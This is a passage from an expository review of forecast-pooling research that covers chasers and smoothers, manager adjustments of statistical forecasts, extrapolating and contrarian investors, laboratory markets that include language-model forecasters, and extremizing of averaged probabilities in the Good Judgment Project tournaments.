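The ideal weight on the latest sales figure, 61.8%, lies between the two groups' weights, so mixing their forecasts can bring the pool close to it. Because 76% of the students are chasers, a plain average of all the forecasts puts 68% of the weight on the latest figure. There are too few smoothers to offset all of the chasers' overreaction. Averaging the forecasts within each group and then averaging the two means gives the groups equal weight. This lowers the weight on the latest figure to 57%, a slight underreaction.

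The table shows how much forecast error these differences would cause if every member of a group used exactly that group's weight. It leaves out individual noise, the imaginary trends and the pull towards 597.

| Forecast | Weight on latest sales | Squared error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 78% | 2.8% |
| Smoothers | 36.5% | 10.7% |
| Average of all students | 68% | 0.5% |
| Average of the two group means | 57% | 1.0% |

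Both pools are more accurate than either group alone. The ideal pool would be about two-thirds chasers, so the students' actual mixture, though uneven, happens to be slightly better than an even split. Pooling improves only a little on the chasers because most of the error comes from surprises that affect all forecasters. Under the same assumptions, the two groups' errors would have a correlation of about +0.89.

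As with the trend weights in the previous section, the right mixture depends on how much of a change lasts. If the variance of the drift were a tenth of that of the disturbance, the ideal weight on the latest figure would be 27%. Chasers and smoothers who kept their habits would both overreact, and no average of their forecasts could correct the error.

Rotterdam School of Management reported that the smoothers' errors mostly cancelled those of the chasers, making the pooled forecast more reliable. This is right about average bias. Over the 18 rounds, chasers forecast a total of 58 units too low and smoothers 355 too high, while all the students together forecast 23 too high, or just over one unit per round. Average sales were about 576 units per round. Pennings describes the smoothers' bias as 61% of average demand, but that compares 18 rounds of error with one round of sales. The bias per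 round was about 3% of average sales. That average combines forecasts that were too high for roughly the first 11 rounds and too low after that.

The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, was 170 units for chasers, 216 for smoothers and 180 for all the students. The last figure is close to the average of the individual students' errors and is not the error of a pooled forecast, so it can't be used to tell whether pooling made the forecasts more accurate. The calculation above suggests a modest gain.

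### Pools with a computerised colleague

Each participant worked with a computer program, not with a participant of the other type. The program played a manager from another department or a neutral one. The participant made a private forecast and then proposed a production quantity, the program proposed its own, and a rule combined the two proposals. The program forecast with the ideal weight of 61.8%, so it could reduce a chaser's overreaction but not cancel it. Averaging a chaser's weight of 78% with 61.8% gives about 70%.

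Participants' assigned roles also biased their forecasts in opposite directions. Some played operations managers, who want to avoid unsold stock, and others played sales managers, who want to avoid running out. Operations managers proposed less than they privately expected to sell, and sales managers proposed more. The gap was about 8% of the forecast even when incentives were based on the whole company's results, and 14% when they were based on the department's.

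Pennings compared several ways of forming the pool:

- A plain average of the two proposals, which everyone used in the first phase.
- Accuracy weights, set by past squared errors as in the lamp shop. The students used these in the second phase.
- Negotiation, in which both sides could revise their proposals over four rounds before the rule averaged the final ones. The professionals used this in the second phase.
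- Bias-corrected weights, which also took account of how far each side had been too high or too low on average. Pennings calculated these afterwards.

Accuracy weights roughly halved the deliberate exaggeration. It also shrank when people negotiated, by 31% to 78% depending on the role and incentive, although Pennings had expected negotiation to make them more competitive. He could not separate the effect of negotiating from the effect of using professionals instead of students.

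The root-mean-square error was 197 with accuracy weights, 204 with negotiation and 128 with bias-corrected weights. The plain average is not in this comparison because the first phase used a different sales series. Pennings, van Dalen and Rook (2019), in *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, describe the drop from 197 to 128 as a 35% reduction in bias, although in the thesis it is a reduction in total error. Participants never worked under the bias-corrected rule, so they could not respond to it. A sales manager who knew that the company would discount his exaggeration might exaggerate more.

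### Trend damping

People usually forecast below a rising sales trend and above a falling one. Psychologists call this trend damping. It looks like the opposite of extrapolation, and why people do it affects whether it could balance an extrapolator's errors.

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations for why people damp trends in their forecasts. People might start from the last figure and not move far enough from it (under-adjustment). They might drift towards the average of the trends they have seen during the experiment. Or they might have learned from life that growth usually slows, as when an animal population runs short of food.

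In one experiment, 243 people forecast from graphs of steady trends with different slopes. On the noisier graphs, the steepest line rose 6.2 pixels per period, but people's forecasts rose only 4.89. The shallowest line rose 0.6, and their forecasts rose 1.20, twice as fast. Under-adjustment can't explain why people exaggerate a shallow trend. Forecasts also depended on the other graphs people saw. For a line with a slope of 3.8, forecasts rose 3.15 when the other lines were shallower and 3.90 when most of the others were steeper.

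People's forecasts may have drifted towards the average trend in the experiment, so Harvey and Reimers ran another in which each person saw only one graph. The 965 people in the analysis still damped straight and accelerating trends. They also exaggerated trends that were flattening out, but that result disappeared when the analysis included people with extreme answers. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the kinds of growth they usually meet. Damping would often be sensible, and they cite a test on 1,001 real series in which it made statistical forecasts more accurate over longer horizons.

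The same person can therefore damp the trend in one product's sales and exaggerate it in another's, much as the overreaction in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment depended on the series. Damping also appears in the average of many people's forecasts, so adding more people would not remove it. Combining their average with a statistical forecast that projects the whole trend forward could offset the damping if actual sales fall between the two forecasts.

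To find a way to predict when a trend will last, Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, judged whether the known causes behind each of 126 economic and population series favoured its recent trend. They then compared Holt's exponential smoothing, which projects the trend, with a forecast of no change. In the 84 series where the causes favoured the trend, Holt's method had about half the error of the no-change forecast. In the 20 where the causes opposed it, the no-change forecast had 18% less error one year ahead and 40% less six years ahead.

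Armstrong and Collopy also used these judgments to weight a combination of four statistical methods. For the 104 series whose causes they could identify, this cut the median error of six-year forecasts from 14.3% to 12.5%. An equal-weight combination had an error of 19.6%. Unequal weights did better here partly because they drew on knowledge about each series that can't be estimated from a short record of past errors.

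### Managers and statistical models

A manager and a statistical model may differ more than two managers do, because the manager knows things that are not in the sales history. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, proposed giving the model and the manager equal weight. In all five business forecasting situations they studied, a combination beat both the model and the manager alone. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, by 0.09 over the better of the two. That is a 16% improvement, which implies that the better one alone explained a little over half of the variation.

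The combination beat its best member, which is a strong result, but it provides little evidence about opposite biases. A constant bias usually doesn't affect R², so a manager who always forecasts 20% too high can still score well. The gain more likely came from the manager and the model each picking up changes that the other missed.

A smaller test does suggest bracketing. Armstrong (2001), in a review also titled *Combining Forecasts*, describes Weinberg's study of attendance at 15 performing-arts events. The managers' forecasts were off by 34.8% on average and a statistical model's by 31.2%, while the average of the two was off by 28.9%. If the manager and the model had always erred on the same side, the average would have been off by 33.0%, so at some events one forecast must have been too high and the other too low, even though the managers had the model's forecasts when they made their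 own.

#### When managers adjust the model

In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) studied the more common practice of letting managers adjust the model's forecast, at three manufacturers and a retailer. Managers at the manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their software's forecasts. Their upward changes averaged 57.5% and their downward changes averaged 21.7%.

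Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If managers had been allowed only to lower forecasts, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. More than a third of their upward adjustments raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin put this down to optimism, partly because they found no evidence that managers had merely misjudged the timing of promotions.

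Small adjustments helped little and sometimes did harm. Large ones tended to help, probably because a manager needs a good reason to risk a big change. The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but many of its forecasters were estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, so their figures were too high as sales forecasts.

Fildes and Goodwin give an example in which the software forecasts 600 units, a manager raises this to 650 and the company sells 580. The average of the two forecasts is 625, which is closer to actual sales than the manager's forecast but further off than the software's. If the company had sold 630, the forecasts would have bracketed the result and their average would have been 5 units off. When a manager starts from the model's forecast, the half-and-half rule halves the adjustment. This helps when the adjustment is in the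 right direction but too large, and it limits the damage when the adjustment is in the wrong direction.

Combining a manager's optimistic forecast with one from a model that has no optimistic bias can reduce the bias but can't cancel it. That would take a forecaster who is usually too low, and some companies may have one. Armstrong cites a survey of sales forecasters in which 70.4% preferred to forecast too low and 14.6% preferred to forecast too high. The survey recorded preferences, whereas Fildes and Goodwin measured what managers did, but it suggests that the direction of the bias varies between companies. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) instead uses statistical models to correct managers' biases directly.

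### How rarely errors offset each other

Armstrong's review covers decades of research on combining forecasts of sales, company earnings, the weather and the economy. He writes that forecasters' errors would ideally be negatively related so that they could cancel, but that this is rare. Forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly. Across 30 comparisons, equal-weight averages reduced errors by an average of 12.5% relative to the typical individual forecast, with a range from 3% to 24%. Armstrong found that combinations sometimes met the harder standard of beating their best member, but only under ideal conditions.

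One of the studies he reviews shows how high the correlations can be. Batchelor and Dua combined the forecasts of 22 economists and found that averaging any two reduced the squared error by 9.2% on average, while averaging ten reduced it by 16.4%. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the squared error by

(1 − 1/n) × (1 − ρ)

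Both of Batchelor and Dua's figures imply a correlation of about 0.82 between economists' errors. At that level, averaging the forecasts of even an unlimited number of economists could reduce the squared error by only about 18%.

Combining forecasts made by different methods reduces error more than combining forecasts made by the same method. Lobo and Nair, also in Armstrong's review, studied forecasts of quarterly earnings for 96 firms. Averaging two sets of forecasts based on professional analysts' judgment reduced the percentage error by 0.6% compared with the average error of the two sets. Averaging two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, and averaging a judgmental forecast with an extrapolation reduced it by 5.2%.

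## Investors who expect trends to continue and investors who expect reversal

Few sales forecasters err in opposite directions, but a sizeable minority of stock market investors expect recent movements to reverse. Investors also trade on their forecasts, which moves the prices they are trying to forecast.

### Survey answers and real trades

*Contrarians, Extrapolators, and Stock Market Momentum and Reversal* (Atmaz, Gulen and colleagues, 2024) used Gallup surveys of investors' expected stock market returns to classify investors by how their expectations responded to recent market performance. About 60% were extrapolators, who expected higher returns after a good run, about 20% were contrarians, who expected lower returns, and the remaining 20% were unbiased. The findings held under other ways of classifying investors and other periods of past returns.

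A plain average of these investors' forecasts would lean towards extrapolation unless contrarians leaned three times as strongly as extrapolators. Contrarians also put more weight on the most recent performance than extrapolators do, so they correct their expectations sooner.

People's survey answers may not match how they invest. Andersen and colleagues tested this by having people make forecasts in a laboratory, with money at stake, and then linking each person's bias to Danish administrative records of that person's share trades. On average the participants extrapolated, but a large minority were contrarian. In the 2024 version of the paper, Andersen and colleagues reported that extrapolators bought past winners and contrarians bought past losers. In the published abstract, they claim only that extrapolators bought stocks with higher past returns than contrarians did.

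The effect is moderate. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, a person whose bias was one standard deviation higher bought stocks with past-year returns about three percentage points higher. The abstract of a 2023 seminar at the Toulouse School of Economics gave 5.7 points, so the estimate fell by almost half as the work went on. The abstract also reported that investors with a higher bias did not perform better.

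Investors' own gain on a stock affected their selling more than the stock's return over the past year did. Extrapolators were less likely to sell stocks on which they had made large gains, and they moved more money into shares after the market had risen. Bias helped predict what people did in their trades, but it was a poor predictor of when they traded.

These results are correlations, and people who extrapolate may differ from contrarians in other ways. *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. Researchers surveyed customers of an online bank and told half of them that, historically, the market's return in one period had barely predicted its return in the next. Among customers who had believed in reversal, those who were told this bought significantly less equity during the Covid-19 crash months later. Belief in reversal had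 apparently been prompting people to buy as prices fell.

Investors can also pool their judgments by working in teams. *Do teams alleviate or exacerbate overreaction in beliefs?* (Barahona, Cassella and colleagues, 2026) found in randomized experiments that teams overreacted less than individuals to recent investment performance. This was mainly because the most biased member chose to influence the decision less, not because members had opposite biases. An earlier version of the paper studied US fund managers and found that working in a team reduced members' extrapolation by 75%. A simple average couldn't have done that if every member extrapolated.

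### How forecasts enter the price

If most investors expect a share to do well, they buy it and its price rises straight away, whereas customers would not have bought more lamps if both employees in the lamp shop had forecast 150 for June.

Thesmar and Verner (2026), in *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, describe this effect with a small model. A proportion α of investors extrapolates, so the return they expect is the correct expected return plus μ times the last return. The other investors expect the correct figure. The price has to settle where investors together want to hold exactly the shares that exist, and this requires

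correct expected return = required return − α × μ × last return

The required return, which the model holds constant, is what investors as a group demand for bearing the market's risk. Suppose it is 8%, half of investors extrapolate, and μ is 0.2.

| Last return | Correct expected return | Extrapolators expect | Other investors expect | Average of all investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | 6% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
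| −20% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 8% |

The average forecast is always 8%, because the price adjusts until it is, so averaging these investors' survey answers would not distinguish good years from bad ones. Trading has already pooled their forecasts and built the extrapolators' bias into the price, which is too high after a rise and too low after a fall.

Opposite biases can offset each other in this kind of market without anyone averaging forecasts. If the other half of investors were contrarians who subtracted 0.2 times the last return, their selling after a rise would balance the extrapolators' buying. The correct expected return would then be 8% every year, as if nobody were biased.

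In the table, the unbiased investors expect lower returns after a good year, so they would look like contrarians in a survey. They are right only because the extrapolators have pushed the price too high. Whether expecting a reversal is an error therefore depends on how many other investors are extrapolating.

Thesmar and Verner also have evidence of investors who expect reversal. They used an independent research firm's forecasts to calculate the market return that its analysts expected in each year from 1956 to 2024. These expectations fell after high returns and predicted later returns. The expectations of individual investors and professional forecasters were weakly or negatively correlated with those of the analysts.

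Averaging individual investors' expectations with the research firm's would probably have weakened the firm's forecasts. Powell reports in *Chasing returns* that, of nine measures of investors' expectations, only the firm's reliably predicted returns. Over longer horizons, individual investors' optimism tended to come before weaker returns. The firm's analysts were too optimistic on average, expecting about 13% a year when the market returned about 11%. Most of their advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for how expensive shares were, so they may have been doing little more than noticing high prices, which a simple formula could do as well.

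### Why momentum comes before reversal

In stock markets, gains tend to continue for a while (momentum) and partly reverse over longer periods. A model by Atmaz and colleagues, in which extrapolators and contrarians trade with each other, produces both patterns. Extrapolators' optimism after good news can explain why the price eventually falls back, and contrarians help explain why it doesn't jump to its peak at once.

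A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Good news raises the value of a share from 100 to 110. Extrapolators, 60% of investors, at first value it 5 too high, and their error shrinks by a tenth each month. Contrarians, 20% of investors, at first value it 15 too low, and their error halves each month. The other 20% value it correctly. The price is the average of all investors' valuations.

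| Months after the news | Extrapolators' effect on the price | Contrarians' effect on the price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | −3.0 | 110.0 |
| 1 | +2.7 | −1.5 | 111.2 |
| 3 | +2.2 | −0.4 | 111.8 |
| 12 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 110.8 |
| 24 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 110.2 |

On the day of the news, the biases cancel exactly and the price is right. The price then rises for three months as the contrarians give up their pessimism, and falls back slowly as the extrapolators lose their optimism. So opposite biases of equal weight keep a price accurate only if they also fade at the same speed. The same would be true of a pooled forecast updated every month.

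Atmaz and colleagues tested three predictions that link the two groups' sizes and habits to momentum and later returns, and the survey data supported all three.

Daniel, Klos and Rottke (2022) found a similar pattern without surveys in *The Dynamics of Disagreement*. They studied stocks that had made large gains or losses and that pessimists could not easily bet against, and inferred investors' beliefs from returns and measures of disagreement. One group appeared to overreact to news and stay biased for about five years. The other appeared to underreact and was unbiased after about a year. This second group resembles Pennings's smoothers more than contrarians. Like contrarians, they would hold the price down for a while after good news, so momentum does not require anyone to expect a reversal.

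### Laboratory markets where forecasts set the price

In real markets, nobody knows the correct price with certainty, so Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, created markets in which the correct price was 60. The experiment, first described in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), had 78 participants in Amsterdam, divided into 13 markets of six. In each of 50 rounds, participants forecast the next price. They could see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the others' forecasts.

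A formula then set each price from the average of the six forecasts, plus a small random disturbance. In some markets, high forecasts raised the price, as in share trading:

price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

In the others, high forecasts lowered it, as when farmers who expect a good price plant more and create a glut:

price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

In both cases, if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. Participants earned 1,300 points a round minus an amount that grew with the square of their error, and they earned nothing if they missed by 7 or more. Suppose five people forecast 66 and one forecasts 60, so the average is 65. Ignoring the random disturbance, they would earn the following.

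| Effect of high forecasts | Price | Each person who forecast 66 | The person who forecast 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price | 64.8 | 1.2 too high, earns 1,259 | 4.8 too low, earns 698 |
| Lower the price | 55.2 | 10.8 too high, earns 0 | 4.8 too high, earns 698 |

In the first market, high forecasts raise the price, so the group's average forecast misses the price by only 1/21 of its distance from 60. A shared mistake therefore nearly comes true, and the person who knew the correct value and forecast 60 earned far less than the others. When high forecasts lower the price instead, the average misses by nearly twice its distance from 60, and people quickly learn that they are wrong.

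The participants behaved accordingly. In markets where high forecasts lowered the price, it quickly converged to its equilibrium of 60. Where high forecasts raised the price, it was likely to swing widely and stay away from 60 for long periods.

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, compared the forecasting rules participants seemed to use. Each rule starts from a mix of the last price, the person's own last forecast and 60, and adds β times the latest price change. β is positive for people who expect trends to continue and negative for people who expect them to reverse. After an initial learning phase, β averaged 0.67 where high forecasts raised the price, so a participant with that β who had just seen the price rise by 3 would add about 2 to the forecast. Where high forecasts lowered the price, β averaged zero.

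In the markets with self-reinforcing trends, every participant seemed to follow trends to some extent. Different people took part in the two kinds of market, but chance is unlikely to have put all the trend-followers into one of them. The mixture of biases therefore depends on the market as well as on the people. Contrarians recruited for a pool might stop being contrarian after some rounds in a market with self-reinforcing trends.

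#### Why a mixed group would not last

Suppose higher forecasts raise the price in a market, and the price has just gone from 60 to 63. If six trend-followers each add 0.67 times that change to the latest price, they forecast 65.0 and the next price is 64.8. If three of the six instead expect a reversal and subtract the same amount, those three forecast 61.0. The group's average forecast is then 63.0 and the next price is 62.9, so the rise stops.

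Mixing opposite biases would steady this market's price but make its participants' forecasts less accurate. In the mixed group, the trend-followers miss by 2.2 and the reversal-predictors by 1.9. In the group of six trend-followers, everyone misses by 0.2, although the price is further from 60. A participant paid for accuracy therefore does better by following the trend, and when everyone does so, the price swings grow.

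Where high forecasts lower the price, the 0.67 rule would make prices unstable. If all six participants used it, starting each forecast from the last price, each swing away from 60 would soon be almost twice as large as the one before.

Outside the laboratory, the two biases may dominate at different times. *Booms busts and behavioural heterogeneity* models traders who expect either that the price will return to its fundamental value or that its trend will continue. They gradually switch to whichever rule has recently done better. While a trend lasts, trend-following does well and attracts more traders, whose trading extends the trend. Traders abandon a rule when its losses become too large. In the model, these self-reinforcing phases explain why the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has spent long periods far from estimates of its fundamental value.

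These traders resemble the manager who weighted the two employees' forecasts by their past errors. The manager's rule had no effect on how many lamps customers bought, but traders who weight by recent accuracy help to move the price. Their rule would also give trend-followers the most influence just before a trend broke.

### Language models as the forecasters

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the experiment in March and April 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each market, six copies of one model made forecasts for 50 rounds. The instructions were similar to those given to people and stated how forecasts would affect the price. The researchers varied how many of its own earlier messages each copy could see and how random its answers were.

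Like people, the models followed trends in markets where high forecasts raised the price, and their β was close to zero in markets where high forecasts lowered it. In the first kind of market, GPT-4's β was close to the human value of 0.67, while GPT-3.5's was higher.

However, prices moved differently in the human and AI markets. In markets where high forecasts raised the price, GPT-4's prices soon settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5's had large swings that took much longer to reverse than those in human markets. In markets where high forecasts lowered the price, it typically reached 60 within ten rounds with people, 10 to 15 with GPT-4 and about 25 with GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 had access to only one earlier message, its prices did not settle.

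The copies also varied less than people did, which makes it harder for their errors to cancel out. In one GPT-3.5 market, the price kept rising until round 39, when one copy ended the bubble by forecasting 2.5 less than it had the round before. The copy still predicted a further rise in its written reasoning, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower number to randomness. For a short time afterwards, some copies expected a rebound and others a further fall, but eventually they all followed the price down.

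Mixing different models could supply more variety. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), models traded an asset whose correct value was 14 in all 30 periods. In markets of 20 copies of one model, the average squared distance between the price and 14 ranged from 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.4 for GPT-3.5. The same measure was 429.8 for the average price across 19 human markets. Two of the models erred in opposite directions, with GPT-3.5's prices climbing steadily above 14 and those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro falling well below it before recovering.

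Henning and colleagues then ran three markets with four copies of each of the six models. The average squared distance was 5.9, compared with an average of 9.0 across the six single-model results, but four of the six models had done better than 5.9 on their own. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the mixed markets, and the third had a bubble. Three runs are too few to show whether opposite biases made the difference.

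People and GPT-3.5 also erred in opposite directions when they forecast the next price. On average, people's forecasts were 1.5 too low and GPT-3.5's were 2.4 too high. But they were forecasting prices in separate markets, and people might well have forecast differently if they had been trading with GPT-3.5.

Later work found less rational trading. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that language models in simulated auctions extrapolated, giving the most weight to recent prices, and that their markets reproduced several patterns from classic experiments with people. Changing the instructions strengthened or weakened particular habits, which made price bubbles much larger or smaller. It might therefore be possible to prompt some language models in a pool to predict reversals, though their bias would not necessarily be the right size to offset the other models' biases.

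## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments and the caution of averaged crowds

Forecasting tournaments ask thousands of people hundreds of questions whose answers the forecasters don't affect, such as whether a prime minister will resign. Investors help to move the prices they are trying to forecast, so tournaments show more directly what pooling does to people's errors. Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania that competed in IARPA's tournaments.

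### Training, teams and superforecasters

The project competed with four other university groups to produce the most accurate probabilities, while running randomized experiments on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 outcomes. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Volunteers could update their forecasts until a question closed, and they received a fixed payment regardless of accuracy.

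In the first year, some volunteers took a 45-minute probability course that advised them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others took a course on imagining alternative futures, which helped less, or had no training. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to discuss the questions in online teams.

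For the second year, the researchers put 60 of the best performers into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. The table shows average Brier scores from that year at different stages while questions were open. Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that is twice as large on yes-or-no questions, so the table shows their figures divided by two.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
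|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In a team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In a team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training and teamwork together cut the score by 28%, and superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained people working alone. The researchers chose the superforecasters for their records, not at random. They also worked harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams averaged 1.6.

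In the first year, people who could see others' forecasts were more accurate than people who worked alone, and team members were more accurate still. Mellers and colleagues take this as strong evidence against the view that forecasters should stay independent. But these scores measure individual accuracy. As in the lamp shop, borrowing from a colleague's forecast can make a person more accurate while making the pool less accurate.

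### Why the average is too close to 50%

Suppose the lamp shop normally sells 100 lamps in June. One employee hears that a hotel will buy 10 extra, and the other hears that a school will buy 10 extra. Each forecasts 110, the best forecast given what each knows. Their average is also 110, but someone who had heard both pieces of news would forecast 120. Satopää and Ungar (2015) propose correcting for this by moving averages of quantities further from the usual figure.

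Averaged probabilities have the same problem, as Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. A forecaster who knows that she is missing information sensibly stays closer to 50%. Averaging preserves that caution, even though the group has more information than any of its members.

For example, suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each have an independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Each answers 70% when her clue favours the event and 30% when it doesn't, so both are perfectly calibrated. When both clues favour the event, the average is 70%. But each clue alone makes the odds 7 to 3, and the odds from independent clues multiply, giving 49 to 9, or a probability of 84.5%. The average of these calibrated forecasts is too cautious whenever the forecasters agree.

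Extremizing tries to undo this. The usual method converts the average to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. On this scale 50% is 0, 70% is 0.85 and 30% is −0.85. The method multiplies the log-odds by a factor a, and converting the result back to a probability gives

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, the log-odds of 70% rise from 0.85 to 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of 84.5%, the correct forecast when both clues favour the event. An average of 30% becomes 15.5%. When the clues conflict, the average is 50% and stays the same. Over many questions, each forecaster alone would have a Brier score of 0.210, their average 0.193 and the extremized average 0.181.

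Random error makes averages even more cautious, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100%. Suppose the best forecast is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. One person overstates the odds threefold and answers 96.4%, and another understates them threefold and answers 75%. Their errors are equal and opposite in log-odds, but their average is 85.7%. Averaging the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 90%. This method doesn't help the two forecasters with different clues, because two answers of 70% average to 70% on either scale.

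In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) address both problems with a formula that has one parameter to estimate, which controls how far to extremize. They fitted it to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

#### How much extremizing helped

Baron and colleagues looked for the best factor on 80 two-option questions from the project's first year. For each question, they split forecasters into two groups by how highly they rated their own expertise.

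| Forecasters | Type of pool | Best factor a | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher self-rated expertise | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| Higher self-rated expertise | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

Stretching the scale doesn't change which forecast is in the middle, so Baron and colleagues attribute the extremizing that the median needs to missing information alone, and the extra extremizing that the mean needs to random error. The more expert group's mean forecast was slightly more accurate than the less expert group's before extremizing, but extremizing reversed the order. People who know less may differ more in which facts they know, which would make their average more overcautious. These gains are best cases, because Baron and colleagues chose each extremizing factor using the same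 questions on which they measured the improvement.

Extremizing corrects an error that the whole pool shares, which averaging cannot do. Adding more forecasters of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. In a separate analysis of crowds of untrained individuals, Satopää and colleagues found that the noise reduction from plain averaging improved the Brier score by about 0.07, but averaging also increased bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Larger crowds reduced noise slightly more but were just as biased towards 50%.

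Individual forecasters in the project were often overconfident, which pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%. Mellers and colleagues found that when people were completely certain of an outcome early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time. Missing information keeps forecasts near 50%, so the two effects can partly cancel within a single pool. The best factor depends on which is stronger. Baron and colleagues mention later cases in which it was below 1, probably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses the term "anti-extremizing" for moving an average closer to the middle and discusses when it is appropriate.

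#### Weighting the forecasters

The Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts also gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, and it dropped older forecasts. Satopää and colleagues tested these steps separately and together, along with a third step that recalibrated the pooled forecast, using past outcomes to shift it up or down and make it more or less extreme.

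Recalibration alone did about as well as all three steps combined. In the combination, it accounted for nearly all of the reduction in bias, while dropping old forecasts and weighting each reduced noise by about the same amount. Recalibration sometimes added noise to long-range forecasts, perhaps because it was fitted to chance patterns.

### When extremizing backfires

Suppose both forecasters in the earlier example have the same clue instead of different ones. They still answer 70% when it favours the event, but now the event happens 70% of the time in those cases. Extremizing their average to 84.5% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231. A manager who sees two answers of 70% therefore can't tell whether to extremize without knowing what information the answers were based on. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites work that ties the right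 amount of extremizing to how much the forecasters' information differs.

Satopää and colleagues tested this on the tournament data. Their most sophisticated statistical method estimates how much of the forecasters' disagreement comes from different information and, in large crowds, usually extremizes the average accordingly. When people had worked alone, it was the most successful of the statistical methods that need no past results, although prediction markets improved accuracy more. They then formed crowds of ten and varied how many members had worked on the same team. When nearly all were teammates, the method did worse than an average taken on a stretched scale similar to log-odds.

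Teammates had already shared what they knew, so most of their remaining disagreement was noise, and the method treated some of that noise as information. For superforecasters, who also worked in teams, the differences between the statistical methods that need no past results were small and not statistically significant. Satopää and colleagues conclude that simply averaging superforecasters' forecasts works best.

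Extremizing from 50% can also move a forecast the wrong way. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing as moving a forecast away from the prior, the probability forecasters would give before seeing specific evidence. Suppose a type of event happens 20% of the time, and two forecasters with different evidence both answer 30%. Both have evidence that the event is more likely than usual, so the combined forecast should be above 30%. Doubling the distance from 20% in log-odds gives 42%, whereas doubling the distance from 50% gives 15.5%. The example is realistic, because the status quo changed on only about 19% of the tournament questions that Satopää analysed.

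The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also raises the objection that the extremizing factor gives researchers another number to adjust. Someone who chooses the factor after the outcomes are known can make almost any pool seem to need extremizing.

### How much of the superforecasters' advantage is less noise

The model that Satopää developed with Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers to separate bias from noise is known as the BIN model, for bias, information and noise. It treats each event as the result of many signals, which add up to a hidden total. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster adds up the signals he has noticed, some of them irrelevant, and turns his own total into a probability as though it contained no bias or noise. Three quantities then describe a group of forecasters:

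- bias = average of the forecasters' totals − average of the true totals
- information = covariance between the forecasters' totals and the true totals
- noise = variance of the forecasters' totals − information

The true totals have a variance of 1, so a forecaster with no bias, no noise and information of 1 would always be right. The researchers used forecasts made 30 days before the outcome and reworded questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. On this scale, superforecasters had a noise level of 0.28, compared with 1.02 for untrained people working alone, and an information level of 0.60, compared with 0.32.

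To measure how much each of these differences affected accuracy, the researchers changed bias, information and noise from one group's level to the other's, one at a time, and recorded how much the expected Brier score fell at each step. The size of each fall depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged the results over all six orders.

| Superforecasters compared with | Total reduction in Brier score | From less noise | From less bias | From more information |
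|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained teams | 33.3% | 16.9 points | 10.0 points | 6.4 points |
| Untrained individuals | 46.6% | 23.5 points | 15.0 points | 8.1 points |

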